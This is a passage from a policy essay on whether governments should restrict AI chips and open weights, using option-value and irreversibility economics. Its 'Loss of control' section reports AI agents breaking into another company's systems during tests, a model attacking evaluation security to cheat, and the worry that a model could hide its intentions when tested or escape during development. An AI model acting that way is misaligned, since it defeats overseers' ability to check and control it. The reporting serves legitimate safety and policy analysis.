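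But restraint by a few suppliers doesn't prevent a release if others still publish. When Alibaba kept its flagship closed in the spring, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing. American companies that already keep their best weights private resemble the three reluctant suppliers in the example, and a rule that made them more reluctant would hardly change the odds of a release. Beijing could change those odds a great deal, because it has authority over most of the suppliers that publish.

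Even a group that included the Chinese companies would lose the power to withhold a given ability once training became cheap enough for companies outside the group. Restrictions on chips could slow this. Amodei supports them partly because they make it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law. They are one of the few ways a single country can affect what suppliers elsewhere can publish.

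The most useful evidence for choosing between these conclusions would be test results on each dangerous ability for every developer that might publish. Existing comparisons mostly measure how far behind the best open model is, but a government considering an agreement needs to know how far behind the best open model would be if everyone in the agreement held back. The agreement would achieve almost nothing if the best developer outside it were two months behind, whereas a two-year gap would give defenders time for a great deal of work.

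It would also help to see how China applies its new rule. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far above the proposed limit. If Beijing automatically licenses the publication of such models, each company will still decide for itself what to release. If it refuses some licenses on safety grounds, one government will be deciding for several suppliers, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing could cover most of the developers that matter.

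Amodei's proposed tests face the same difficulty as any such agreement, because a country that refused to take part could let its developers publish untested models. He accepts that the tests would have to be global and would need the Chinese government's support. He thinks China may support tests for biological weapons risks, since preventing these weapons is in its interest too. Tests for hacking would be harder to agree on, because the American and Chinese governments both want to be able to hack.

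## Option value and the choice of threshold

Tests before release and restrictions on exports both give a government time to find out what an AI technology can do before taking an irreversible step. Meanwhile, people who could have used the technology go without it. Since the 1970s economists have studied when the benefits of waiting to learn outweigh the losses from delay, mostly in decisions about wild land and pollution. Their methods can quantify how far irreversibility should make a government lean towards withholding AI.

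### The irreversibility effect

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wild land when it can't be restored afterwards and its future value is uncertain. They showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more later has a stronger case for delaying an irreversible step than one who doesn't. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

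Suppose a government can dam a valley this decade, next decade or never. A dam built now brings a net benefit of 1 this decade. Next decade it will bring either a benefit of 10 or a loss of 8, with equal probability. Building now is therefore worth 2 on average: 1 this decade plus (10 − 8)/2 = 1 the next. If the government waits and learns nothing, building next decade is worth 1, so it should build now. But if it will know by next decade which outcome to expect, it can wait and build only in the good case. Waiting is then worth 10/2 = 5 on average, so the government should wait.

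The chance to learn raised the value of waiting from 1 to 5. Arrow and Fisher called this difference of 4 the quasi-option value, and most later authors call it option value. It can't be negative, because a government that learns something can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the calculation uses only averages.

A positive option value does not always make waiting the right choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress this point in *Quasi-Option Value* because another economist had confused the option value with the whole net benefit of preserving the land. In the dam example, the government should build now if this decade's benefit is more than 4, the average loss it could avoid by waiting. If the benefit were 6, building now would be worth 7, and the government should do so even though it could learn more by waiting.

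Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this reasoning is mathematically equivalent to a standard theory of business investment, in which the chance to build a factory later resembles a financial option to buy a share. In both cases, waiting has value only if the decision-maker will learn something and can still act on it. A government that withholds AI therefore gains no option value if evidence never arrives or arrives too late for release to bring any benefit.

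### A two-period model of withholding AI

The same reasoning gives a rule for AI. In the first period a government either spreads a technology or withholds it. If it withholds the technology, it may learn before the second period which world it is in, and it can then release the technology if that is safe. The rule depends on six quantities:

- *p* is the probability that AI is a superweapon.
- *B* is the benefit, in each period, of spreading AI if it is a general-purpose technology.
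- *L* is the loss from spreading it if it is a superweapon.
- *h* is the chance that withholding holds, meaning that it prevents this loss.
- *r* is the share of *B* that the government can still obtain in the second period after withholding AI in the first.
- *q* is the chance that the government learns the truth between the two periods. If it doesn't, it continues to withhold.

If the government spreads AI now, it gains *B* twice in the general-purpose world and loses *L* in the superweapon world. The expected value is

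2(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

If it withholds AI first, it gains *rB* in the general-purpose world, but only if it learns the truth. In the superweapon world it still loses *L* if withholding fails. The expected value is

(1 − *p*)*qrB* − *p*(1 − *h*)*L*

Spreading AI now is better when the first value is larger than the second, which simplifies to

(1 − *p*)(2 − *qr*)*B* > *phL*

The left side is the benefit that the government gives up by waiting, and the right side is the loss that it avoids. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

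*p* < (2 − *qr*)*B* / ((2 − *qr*)*B* + *hL*)

The government should spread AI now only if the probability of a superweapon world is below this threshold. The table uses *B* = 10 and *L* = 90, so the possible loss is four and a half times the largest possible gain. In a now-or-never choice, the government learns nothing, so *q* is zero.

| Case | *q* | *r* | *h* | Spread now if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
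| Now or never, withholding certain to hold | 0 | Any | 1 | 18% |
| Certain to learn, no later benefit lost, withholding certain to hold | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Now or never, withholding holds half the time | 0 | Any | 0.5 | 31% |
| Certain to learn, half the later benefit lost, withholding holds half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| As above, but with an even chance of learning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 28% |
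| Certain to learn, half the later benefit lost, withholding holds one time in five | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 45% |

The chance to learn lowers the threshold from 18 to 10 per cent if withholding is certain to hold, and from 31 to 25 per cent in the less favourable case. The option justifies leaning towards withholding by that amount. If either *q* or *r* is zero, the option is worthless and the threshold is the same as for a now-or-never choice.

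Weak restrictions raise the threshold, because a government gives up the same benefits but prevents less harm. This increase can outweigh the reduction from option value. When *h* and *r* are both one half, the threshold is 25 per cent even with certain learning, compared with 18 per cent for a now-or-never choice with perfect restrictions. In general, the threshold is above 18 per cent when *h* is below 1 − *qr*/2. If learning is certain and half the later benefit is lost, the restrictions would have to hold at least three times in four for the threshold to be 18 per cent or lower.

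Option value changes the decision only for a government whose estimate of the probability of a superweapon world lies between the two thresholds. In the less favourable case, these are 25 and 31 per cent, and a government between them should withhold AI because it expects to learn more. A government with an estimate of 20 per cent should spread AI, and one with an estimate of 40 per cent should withhold it, whether or not they have the chance to learn more.

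#### How much the assumptions matter

The rule that a government that learns nothing new keeps withholding AI does not affect the thresholds. Without new evidence, releasing AI in the second period would make sense only if *p* were so low that the government should have released it in the first.

The size of the loss affects the threshold much more than the chance to learn does. The chance to learn can at most halve the odds at which the government should switch from spreading to withholding. If *L* were 900 instead of 90, the threshold in the less favourable case would fall from 25 to about 3 per cent. People who accept the same account of option value will therefore still disagree about what to do if they disagree about whether AI could kill millions.

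That limit of one half follows from dividing time into two equal periods. Suppose instead that the benefit is 2 in each of ten periods, and that the government learns the truth after the first. With perfect restrictions and no later benefit lost, waiting forfeits only one period's benefit, and the threshold falls from 18 to 2 per cent. But if waiting permanently halves the later benefits, the threshold is 11 per cent. A short wait therefore strengthens the case for withholding much more when buyers will return afterwards than when many of them won't. Experience with the H200 suggests that *r* can be low for chips, but it is probably higher for weights.

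The calculation also assumes that what the government learns is true. If tests wrongly cleared a dangerous technology one time in five, the threshold in the less favourable case would rise from 25 to 29 per cent, because waiting would prevent less harm.

A government can also justify a restriction that it expects to fail eventually, if defenders use the delay well to prepare. If their work halved the loss from a later failure, the threshold would fall from 25 to 18 per cent. Raising the chance that the restriction holds from one half to three quarters would lower the threshold by the same amount.

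### When withholding is irreversible too

In the valley example, only building the dam is irreversible. Climate policy is a harder case, because both polluting and preventing pollution have lasting effects. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, and a power company that installs equipment to clean its emissions can't recover the money if the danger turns out to be small. Pindyck (1998) writes in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that these two kinds of irreversibility "work in opposite directions". The lasting damage is a reason to act early, and the unrecoverable cost is a reason to wait.

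Kolstad's *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996) examines the conflict between the irreversibility of pollution and the irreversibility of spending to prevent it. If preventing pollution involves no unrecoverable costs, expecting to learn more is a reason to pollute less now, as Arrow and Fisher's result would suggest. If some of the costs are unrecoverable, uncertainty can favor either a stricter or a looser policy, according to Pindyck's summary.

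In Pindyck's simplest case, the government can permanently cut emissions at an unrecoverable cost, and the harm from each unit of pollution fluctuates unpredictably. The government should wait until the harm is well above the level at which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify acting. With a discount rate of 4 per cent and harm that has no trend but typically fluctuates by 20 per cent a year, his formula sets the threshold at twice that level. If the harm fluctuates by 40 per cent, the threshold rises to 3.7 times that level. In this case, greater uncertainty is a reason to delay the precaution. An export restriction is easier to cancel than a permanent cut in emissions, so a smaller share of its cost is probably unrecoverable, but some still is.

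The kind of uncertainty matters too. Saphores and Carr study investment in cutting pollution when the uncertainty is about the environment. They find that the government should cut emissions immediately if this uncertainty is large enough, but they find no simple rule when it is small, because the two irreversibilities conflict. Anyone who argues that uncertainty about AI favours taking precautions, or waiting before taking them, therefore has to say what the uncertainty is about.

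#### Chips resemble emissions more than dams

Expecting to learn more can even justify less caution now. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) shows that the simplest model of global warming doesn't meet the conditions under which economists had proved the irreversibility effect. Ulph and Ulph then added uncertainty and learning to an existing model of climate costs. For most of the values they tried, a government that expected better information about the damage should cut emissions by less now than one that didn't.

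This can happen partly because each year's emissions add only a little to the total. A government that later learns the damage is severe can make up for some of its earlier pollution by cutting emissions more sharply. It could not have made up for the dam in this way, because the dam would have flooded the whole valley.

Publishing a model's weights is like flooding the valley, because it is all or nothing and publishing less later can't offset it. Selling chips is more like emitting carbon, since each sale adds to a stock that wears out, and a government that regrets this year's sales can sell fewer next year. The argument for waiting is therefore more secure for weights than for moderate chip sales, even setting aside how long a chip lasts.

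The effect may still apply more widely than these climate results suggest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that it holds in more cases than economists had generally recognised, including some in which the benefits in one period depend on choices in another. It fails when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period to get more in another. A government that can't tolerate a few years of lower benefits will therefore find it hard to wait for evidence, even valuable evidence.

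#### Lasting losses from withholding

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more general objection to precaution. He argues that since every course of action carries some risk, a government that tried to guard against all risks could neither act nor refrain from acting. In AI, a rule against taking irreversible risks would forbid both publishing a dangerous model and imposing a restriction that might permanently lose foreign customers.

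Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, adds that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time doesn't run backwards. Growth that a country missed in 2026 can't be recovered. He distinguishes this from two more useful meanings of the word. A step can be irreversible because it removes flexibility that would have been valuable later, or because it destroys something unique. Publishing a model's weights always removes flexibility. It destroys something unique only if the model causes a catastrophe, and *L* already includes that possibility. Giving irreversibility extra weight for the same reason would count the catastrophe twice and exaggerate the case for withholding.

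The two-period model can include a lasting loss from withholding. Let *C* be the harm that withholding does in the general-purpose world beyond the benefits missed in the two periods. It might come from foreign customers who stop trusting American suppliers of other products, or from a competitor such as Huawei taking business elsewhere. The threshold becomes

*p* < ((2 − *qr*)*B* + *C*) / ((2 − *qr*)*B* + *C* + *hL*)

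In the less favourable case, a *C* of 5, half of one period's benefit, raises the threshold from 25 to 31 per cent. This cancels the whole reduction from the chance to learn. Withholding has a flexibility advantage only if the lasting losses it causes are smaller than the value of being able to release later.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the government decides. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. In dependent learning, the government learns only by taking the irreversible step, at least on a small scale, which strengthens the case for taking part of that step now. In their example, a company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out how much oil is there. By contrast, biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone developing the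 land.

If learning requires use, the government also has to know how much use is needed. If a single exploratory well answers the question, there is no reason to drill the whole field. Fisher and Hanemann therefore think that even when learning depends on development, it often justifies only limited development. Economists who have studied AI adoption disagree mainly about how regulators learn, so they give opposite advice.

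#### The case for gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that regulators learn by waiting. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, it causes damage in every sector still using it, and some sectors can't switch back.

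A social planner in this economy lets the least dangerous sectors adopt first. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the planner gradually lets more sectors adopt. In the paper's numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, the disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the new technology couldn't switch back to the old one. Under the paper's formula for updating beliefs, the probability of a disaster falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and 3 per cent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent.

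If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption in this example, partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities. Faster improvement also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay forgoes relatively little of it. When the possible damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead.

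These long delays depend partly on the starting point. In the example, the new technology starts out exactly as good as the old one, so waiting sacrifices no benefit at first. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's adoption rule, even the least dangerous sector would wait about 18 years at the slower growth rate. An AI model that already saves programmers hours a week would justify an earlier start. They warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions and that the true values are very uncertain.

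Their result also depends on adoption being hard to reverse. If every sector could switch back after a disaster, the planner would let each one adopt as soon as the new technology outperformed the old. For AI, this would favour publishing model weights on a much slower schedule than releasing hosted models.

#### The case for learning from use

Gans (2024) replies to Acemoglu and Lensman in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He calls their assumption "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which regulators discover harm only when people use the technology. In his two-period model, wider use in the first period makes regulators more likely to discover any harm before the second.

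Suppose that full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two equally weighted periods, but might also do damage of 50 in each. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt it if the probability of damage were below 20 per cent. If the planner can learn from the first period and reverse adoption before the second, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 33 per cent. Between these thresholds, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period because adoption can be stopped if AI proves harmful and continued for a second period of benefits if it proves safe.

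If adoption can't be reversed, the planner should adopt fully only when the probability is below about 11 per cent. Between 11 and 23 per cent, the best choice is to start on a limited scale, for instance at half scale when the probability is 20 per cent. Above 23 per cent the planner shouldn't adopt at all. (The formulas printed in Gans's manuscript of January 2024 would give 50 and 27 per cent instead of 33 and 23, but at those levels his own payoffs imply an expected loss from adopting.)

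Gans summarises how each kind of learning changes adoption in the first period, compared with having no chance to learn. An optimistic planner is one who would adopt without learning anything more.

| How regulators learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By use | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, possibly faster if pessimistic |
| By waiting or laboratory tests | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

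The case for delay is therefore strongest when regulators can learn about a technology without its being used and can't reverse its adoption, while the case for speed is strongest when they can learn only from use and can withdraw the technology if it proves harmful. Gans adds that laboratory tests may miss harms that depend on how people respond. For example, a social media algorithm can look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once millions use it.

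#### Which kind of learning applies to AI

Both kinds apply to AI, but to different questions. Laboratories can test whether a model finds software vulnerabilities or gives accurate advice about pathogens without releasing it to the public, as AISI and CAISI do. These abilities matter most in deciding whether AI is a superweapon. Laboratory tests provide less information about what people will do after altering a published model or connecting it to new tools. OpenAI's tests also missed the excessive flattery in its 2025 update of GPT-4o, which users noticed soon after its release.

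Use gives better evidence about the general-purpose world than laboratory tests do. A laboratory test can't show how much AI will raise a hospital's productivity, because the hospital has to reorganise its work first. But the hospital can supply that evidence while using a hosted model, so a government can find out whether its own economy benefits without selling chips to a rival or allowing anyone to publish weights.

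Acemoglu and Lensman's planner learns from the absence of disaster, but a government that withholds AI successfully can learn little that way. If no terrorist has a dangerous model, a year without an AI-assisted attack is little evidence of what would have happened if terrorists had one. Such a government has to rely on tests, or on what happens after other suppliers publish. It can learn from each foreign release without releasing anything itself, but the same releases make its restrictions less effective, so *q* may rise just as *h* falls.

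#### Trying a technology on a limited scale

A government can allow limited use of an AI system to gather evidence without committing itself. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, studies a similar choice for companies, which can install an AI system fully, run a small pilot or wait. Tewari works at a venture capital firm, and the paper does not deal with national security. In its model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. A pilot can also be better than full installation when the technology is improving quickly, because a company that commits early may be stuck with an outdated system.

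For AI models, hosted access can serve as the pilot. Suppose hosting a model brings 80 per cent of the first period's benefit, and the government will know by the second period whether it can safely allow publication. Publication would then bring 90 per cent of the second period's benefit. Hosting prevents the harm in the superweapon world 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for withholding the model completely. The other values are those of the less favourable case, and all these numbers are illustrative.

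The government should then allow immediate publication if *p* is below 8 per cent, allow only hosted access if it is between 8 and 57 per cent, and withhold the model completely if it is above 57 per cent. When the only alternative was complete withholding, immediate publication made sense up to 25 per cent. Adding hosted access strengthens the case against both immediate publication and complete withholding, because hosted access provides most of the benefit.

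If customers could easily copy the model's abilities, hosting would protect less. If hosting had a 20 per cent chance of preventing the harm, the range in which it is best would shrink to between 14 and 31 per cent. Hosting also provides no evidence of what fine-tuning would do, because customers don't have the weights. A developer would have to give the weights to vetted researchers to find that out.

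### Is withholding AI really an option?

Adner and Levinthal cautioned in 2004, according to Tewari, that a real option requires more than a sequence of decisions, although people often call any decision they can revisit an option. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss from holding the option, and a meaningful decision about whether to use it. Restrictions on AI only partly meet these conditions.

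A government can legally lift its own restriction, but that right is worth little if nobody wants the technology by then. Someone with a financial option to buy a share at a fixed price can use it without anyone else's consent, whereas the American government's right to approve chip sales to China is useful only if Beijing lets the chips in. If the American government restricts the release of a model's weights, a developer in another country may publish an equivalent first, and the government's choice will then matter much less.

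The buyer of a financial option can lose no more than the price paid for it, but the losses from a restriction on AI have no such limit. They grow as foreign customers find other suppliers and competitors gain experience, and the government may not discover how large they are until it allows sales again. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner faces no foreign competitor, so their calculation omits these losses. A short restriction on a narrow class of models comes closer to limiting them than an open-ended restriction on all advanced chips.

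Finally, officials must decide whether to release the technology once the evidence arrives. They may expect more blame for a release that ends in an attack than for growth that never happened, which gives them a reason to postpone the decision. If they would keep the restriction whatever the evidence showed, *q* is effectively zero, and the government loses the benefits of earlier release without gaining an option.

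## When to switch, in each direction

When changing a policy is expensive, officials can be right to keep it for a while after the evidence has begun to favour the alternative. How long they should wait depends on whether they are withholding AI and considering releasing it, or spreading it and considering stopping.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied when a company should enter or leave a market if the price of its product moves unpredictably. He found that the company should enter only when the price is well above its costs and leave only when the price is well below them. Between these two trigger prices, it should carry on with whatever it is already doing. The right choice therefore depends on the company's past as well as the current price, which economists call hysteresis.

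Suppose it costs $100 to mine a tonne of ore. Opening the mine costs $400 for each tonne of yearly output, closing it is free, and the interest rate is 2.5 per cent. If the price never changed, the owner should open the mine at any price above $110, which covers the running costs and the interest on the $400. An open mine should keep running at any price above $100. But if the price typically fluctuates by 10 per cent a year, Dixit's equations give an opening price of $147 and a closing price of $77. An owner who opens at $120 may regret it if the price falls, and one who closes at $90 will have to pay the $400 again to reopen if the price recovers.

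Even a small unrecoverable cost creates a wide gap between the price at which the owner should open the mine and the price at which they should close it. If opening the mine cost only $40 per tonne, the owner should still wait for the price to rise to $117 before opening it and to fall to $87 before closing it.

In a government's decision, the estimated probability that AI is a superweapon takes the place of the price. Suppose a restriction avoids harm of 90 a month if AI is a superweapon and forgoes a benefit of 10 a month if it is a general-purpose technology. If changing policy cost nothing, the government should withhold AI whenever the probability was above 10 per cent. If each change costs 60 and the government keeps each policy for a year, it should start withholding AI only above 15 per cent and stop only below 5 per cent. Between those figures, two governments with the same evidence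 could reasonably follow opposite policies because they started from different ones.

The two changes rarely cause equal losses. A government that starts withholding AI breaks contracts and loses some customers' trust. A government that stops withholding it gives up the option to wait for better evidence, and can't get that option back after publishing weights. If giving up the option meant a loss of 100 instead of 60, the government should publish only if the probability was below about 2 per cent. If it allowed only hosted access, which it could later close, the loss might be 12, and it could go ahead if the probability was below 9 per cent.

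Dixit's result doesn't cover every kind of project. Helen Weeds (1999) found that a company paying for research with an unpredictable outcome may do best to abandon it quickly, sometimes while it still expects a profit. A government that withholds AI mainly to gain time for tests is in a similar position. If the tests stop producing useful results, the government may have reason to end the restriction earlier than the mine example suggests.

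### A deadline for relaxing a restriction

A restriction worth having in its first month may not be worth having in its twentieth, because it prevents less harm as others obtain the technology. A government can estimate when to lift it by comparing harm and benefit month by month. Let *p* be the probability of a superweapon world, *v* the harm that the restriction avoids each month in that world at full strength, and *b* the benefit that it forgoes each month in the other world. The government should keep the restriction while

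*p* × *v* × (share of the effect left) > (1 − *p*) × *b*

If the effect halves every *T* months, the deadline in months is

*t* = *T* × log₂(*pv* / ((1 − *p*)*b*))

With *p* = 0.2, *v* = 90 and *b* = 10, the restriction at first avoids an expected harm of 18 a month and forgoes an expected benefit of 8. It stops being worthwhile when its effect falls to about 44 per cent of the initial level, which takes 14 months if the effect has a half-life of 12 months and 4.7 months if the half-life is 4 months.

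| Probability of a superweapon world | Deadline with a half-life of 4 months | With a half-life of 12 months | With a half-life of 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None: don't restrict | None: don't restrict | None: don't restrict |
| 20% | 4.7 months | 14 months | 4.7 years |
| 30% | 7.8 months | 23 months | 7.8 years |
| 50% | 13 months | 38 months | 13 years |

Estimates of how long companies can keep an ability private by withholding weights run from around four months upward, while four years is plausible for chips. A government could therefore be right to lift a restriction on weights years before one on chips, even if it imposed both on the same day for the same reason.

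The deadline depends much more on the half-life than on the size of the harm. Doubling the half-life doubles the deadline, but doubling the harm adds only one half-life. If open models catch up within four months, a tenfold increase in the harm extends the deadline by only about 13 months. People who disagree by a factor of ten about how dangerous AI is may therefore differ by only about a year on when to lift such a restriction.

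The formula omits option value. Another month of withholding AI may bring evidence that changes the decision, which is a reason to wait longer. With a half-life of 12 months, valuing the chance of such evidence at 2 a month moves the deadline from 14 months to 19.

It also assumes that the government loses only the current month's benefit by waiting. But buyers may not come back, as the H200 case showed. If each month of waiting also destroyed later benefits worth 5 in the general-purpose world, the deadline would fall from 14 months to 7. Losing future customers could therefore outweigh the option value of waiting.

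Using the delay well also brings the deadline forward. If defenders' work halved the possible harm every 12 months, while the restriction lost half its effect in the same time, the deadline would again be 7 months. In that case the government could lift the restriction early because there would be less harm left to prevent.

A government has to recalculate the deadline as it learns more. If tests in the tenth month raised its estimate of the probability from 20 to 30 per cent, the deadline would move from month 14 to month 23. If the restriction had an expiry date, officials would at least have to redo this calculation to justify renewing it, whereas without one they could keep the restriction by doing nothing.

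### Why a late ban achieves little

A new restriction affects only future releases and deliveries, so a government that has been spreading AI has to act before a dangerous ability spreads. Suppose an ability appears in a private model, and open models match it six months later. If officials need three months to establish that it is dangerous and four more to put a rule into force, the rule will arrive a month late even if they begin on the day the private model appears. They would have to begin at least a month earlier, based on a forecast.

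Official inquiries can take that long. In November 2026, two Republican House committee chairmen published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Open models also lagged by about seven months in AISI's tests on simulated networks. The investigation ended in recommendations, which Congress or the administration would still have to adopt.

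David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, argued in 1980 that people can control a technology early in its life but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that a technology becomes entrenched as people come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds that groups with an interest in keeping the technology then obstruct attempts to control it.

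Chinese open-weight models are already becoming entrenched in American business. The congressional investigators found that Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, that the coding company Anysphere had built its main model on one of Moonshot's, and that the delivery company DoorDash had authorised several Chinese models. They found that such models were widespread but hard to track. The chairmen proposed keeping them out of federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, the administration was considering a milder rule requiring companies to disclose publicly which Chinese models they used. The administration hoped to discourage their use without angering industry or Beijing.

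Neither proposal would affect a hacker who had downloaded the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are a plausible one, since running the largest models takes a lot of them.

AI developers know more in advance than Collingridge's dilemma suggests, at least about hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes pre-release tests of its model GPT-6 Astra. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. A government can act on a result like that without waiting for a criminal to do the same, but it still won't know how many criminals would use the model or how quickly defenders would repair the flaws.

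Collingridge's main advice was to favour decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. Genus and Stirling report that he wanted societies to keep alternatives available and avoid decisions they can't take in small steps. That counts against publishing the weights of a model with untested abilities. But he also saw that competition between companies or countries makes such caution difficult, because each concentrates on moving faster along the same path.

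### Waiting for the first small disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander proposes a test for when to act early. He thinks that voters and politicians resist even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once it begins. He therefore argues that people who worry about AI should use their limited influence to push for early action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

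Alexander is advising campaigners, who expect to lose if they demand a ban now. A government that already has the power to restrict AI has less reason to wait for a disaster to change people's minds. But it still needs support from legislators and industry, so the test can also help it decide which risks are worth the effort.

#### Hacking

Alexander thinks that hacking fails the test. Criminals might use open models to cause billions of dollars in damage, but he expects governments would ban such models long before the internet collapsed. He also says that defenders with their own open models might prevent the damage.

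A ban at that point wouldn't remove the models that criminals already had, though most victims could repair their software and restore data from backups.

It is less clear that governments will react as he expects. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. President Trump still defended light regulation in September, citing competition with China (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). By the end of the month he had set up a task force and signed a non-binding agreement with leading AI companies. In October the task force warned developers that they had to report serious incidents. At a meeting in November, its officials urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي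 على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, a report in Egypt's Shorouk News relaying Bloomberg. Officials also discussed tests of new models at the meeting, but these were voluntary.

The government may have been doing more than it announced. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes a model-review framework that amounts to licensing. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

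The American response was therefore real, but it fell far short of the panic and bans that Alexander predicts. He could reply that the incidents were too small, since they came from companies' own tests and not from criminals using open models. But then his argument depends on the first disaster being large enough to make a government act and small enough for the country to accept, which nobody can ensure.

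China moved towards restrictions in its October draft without waiting for a major disaster. Tencent was one of the companies that had limited their models' hacking abilities. Ding and Anderson quote its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who said in November that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a level where they could do harm. Some developers and governments will evidently act on a forecast, at least when they also have other reasons to keep the technology to themselves.

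#### Biological weapons

Alexander thinks that bioterrorism fails the test too, though he finds it more frightening. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median death toll for the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He expects AI to make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so an early AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one, and the government would respond with a ban.

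He also gives the best objection to this, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If the deadliness of an AI-assisted attack doubled every four months, it would take about three years to go from twice to a thousand times the original level. If attempts happen at random times, the chance of there being none in that period depends on how frequent they are.

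| Average frequency of attempts | Chance of no warning if deadliness doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Once in five years | 55% | 74% |
| Once a year | 5% | 22% |

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will alarm people enough. The table supports the first reply if attempts become common early. The second is weaker, because officials alarmed about hacking may respond with measures, such as incident reporting, that do little about biological threats.

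To serve as a warning, an attempted attack also has to reveal that AI was involved. If the attacker ran an open model on their own computer, investigators might never learn that it had helped. Even if they did, the warning would have to come while the best published model was still only slightly dangerous, with enough time left to stop the next release. Biological weapons therefore come closer to passing the test than Alexander acknowledges, and a government has good reason to restrict models that could help make them before anyone has misused one.

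#### Loss of control

Alexander thinks only an AI takeover passes the test. A sufficiently intelligent system that meant to take power would hide its intentions until it could succeed, so there might be no small disaster first. Researchers might also need years to learn how to prevent a takeover.

The incidents of 2026 suggest there may be some warning, because less capable systems can misbehave openly. In one of them, agents broke into the company Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. OpenAI later built a test based on this incident, giving models extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. OpenAI reports that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra may have learned to respect the rules, but a model that recognised the test and hid its intentions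 would produce the same result, and Alexander worries about this kind of concealment.

Even if the risk of losing control of AI requires early action, banning open weights may not be the right action. Alexander thinks open models add only limited takeover risk, because the best closed models are about six months ahead and, if safe, could help people prepare. Withholding a finished model from the public also doesn't stop a system from escaping while its developer is testing it. The urgent work is research on making models safe and containing them during training.

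### Learning in stages

A developer can move a model from selected users to hosted access for everyone, and only then publish the weights. The first two stages let the developer learn something while it can still withdraw the model.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Selected users | How well the model does real work, and how defenders can use it | All further access |
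| General hosted access | How a large public uses the model and tries to get round its safeguards | All further access, but not answers or copies made by distillation |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | How easily further training adds or restores dangerous abilities | All further access, if customers never receive the weights |
| Published weights | Only what users report or outsiders discover | Nothing already downloaded |

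Fine-tuning on the developer's servers can reveal some of what ordinary hosting misses. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using this stage to prepare for publication will typically not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. But unrestricted fine-tuning would give dangerous abilities to whoever took part, so the developer would have to choose participants carefully.

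Another proposal is to split a model so that the user's device runs one part and the developer's server runs the rest, which the developer could later withdraw. However, attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to keep. A developer could also publish a model in encrypted form, but existing methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

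#### Mythos Preview

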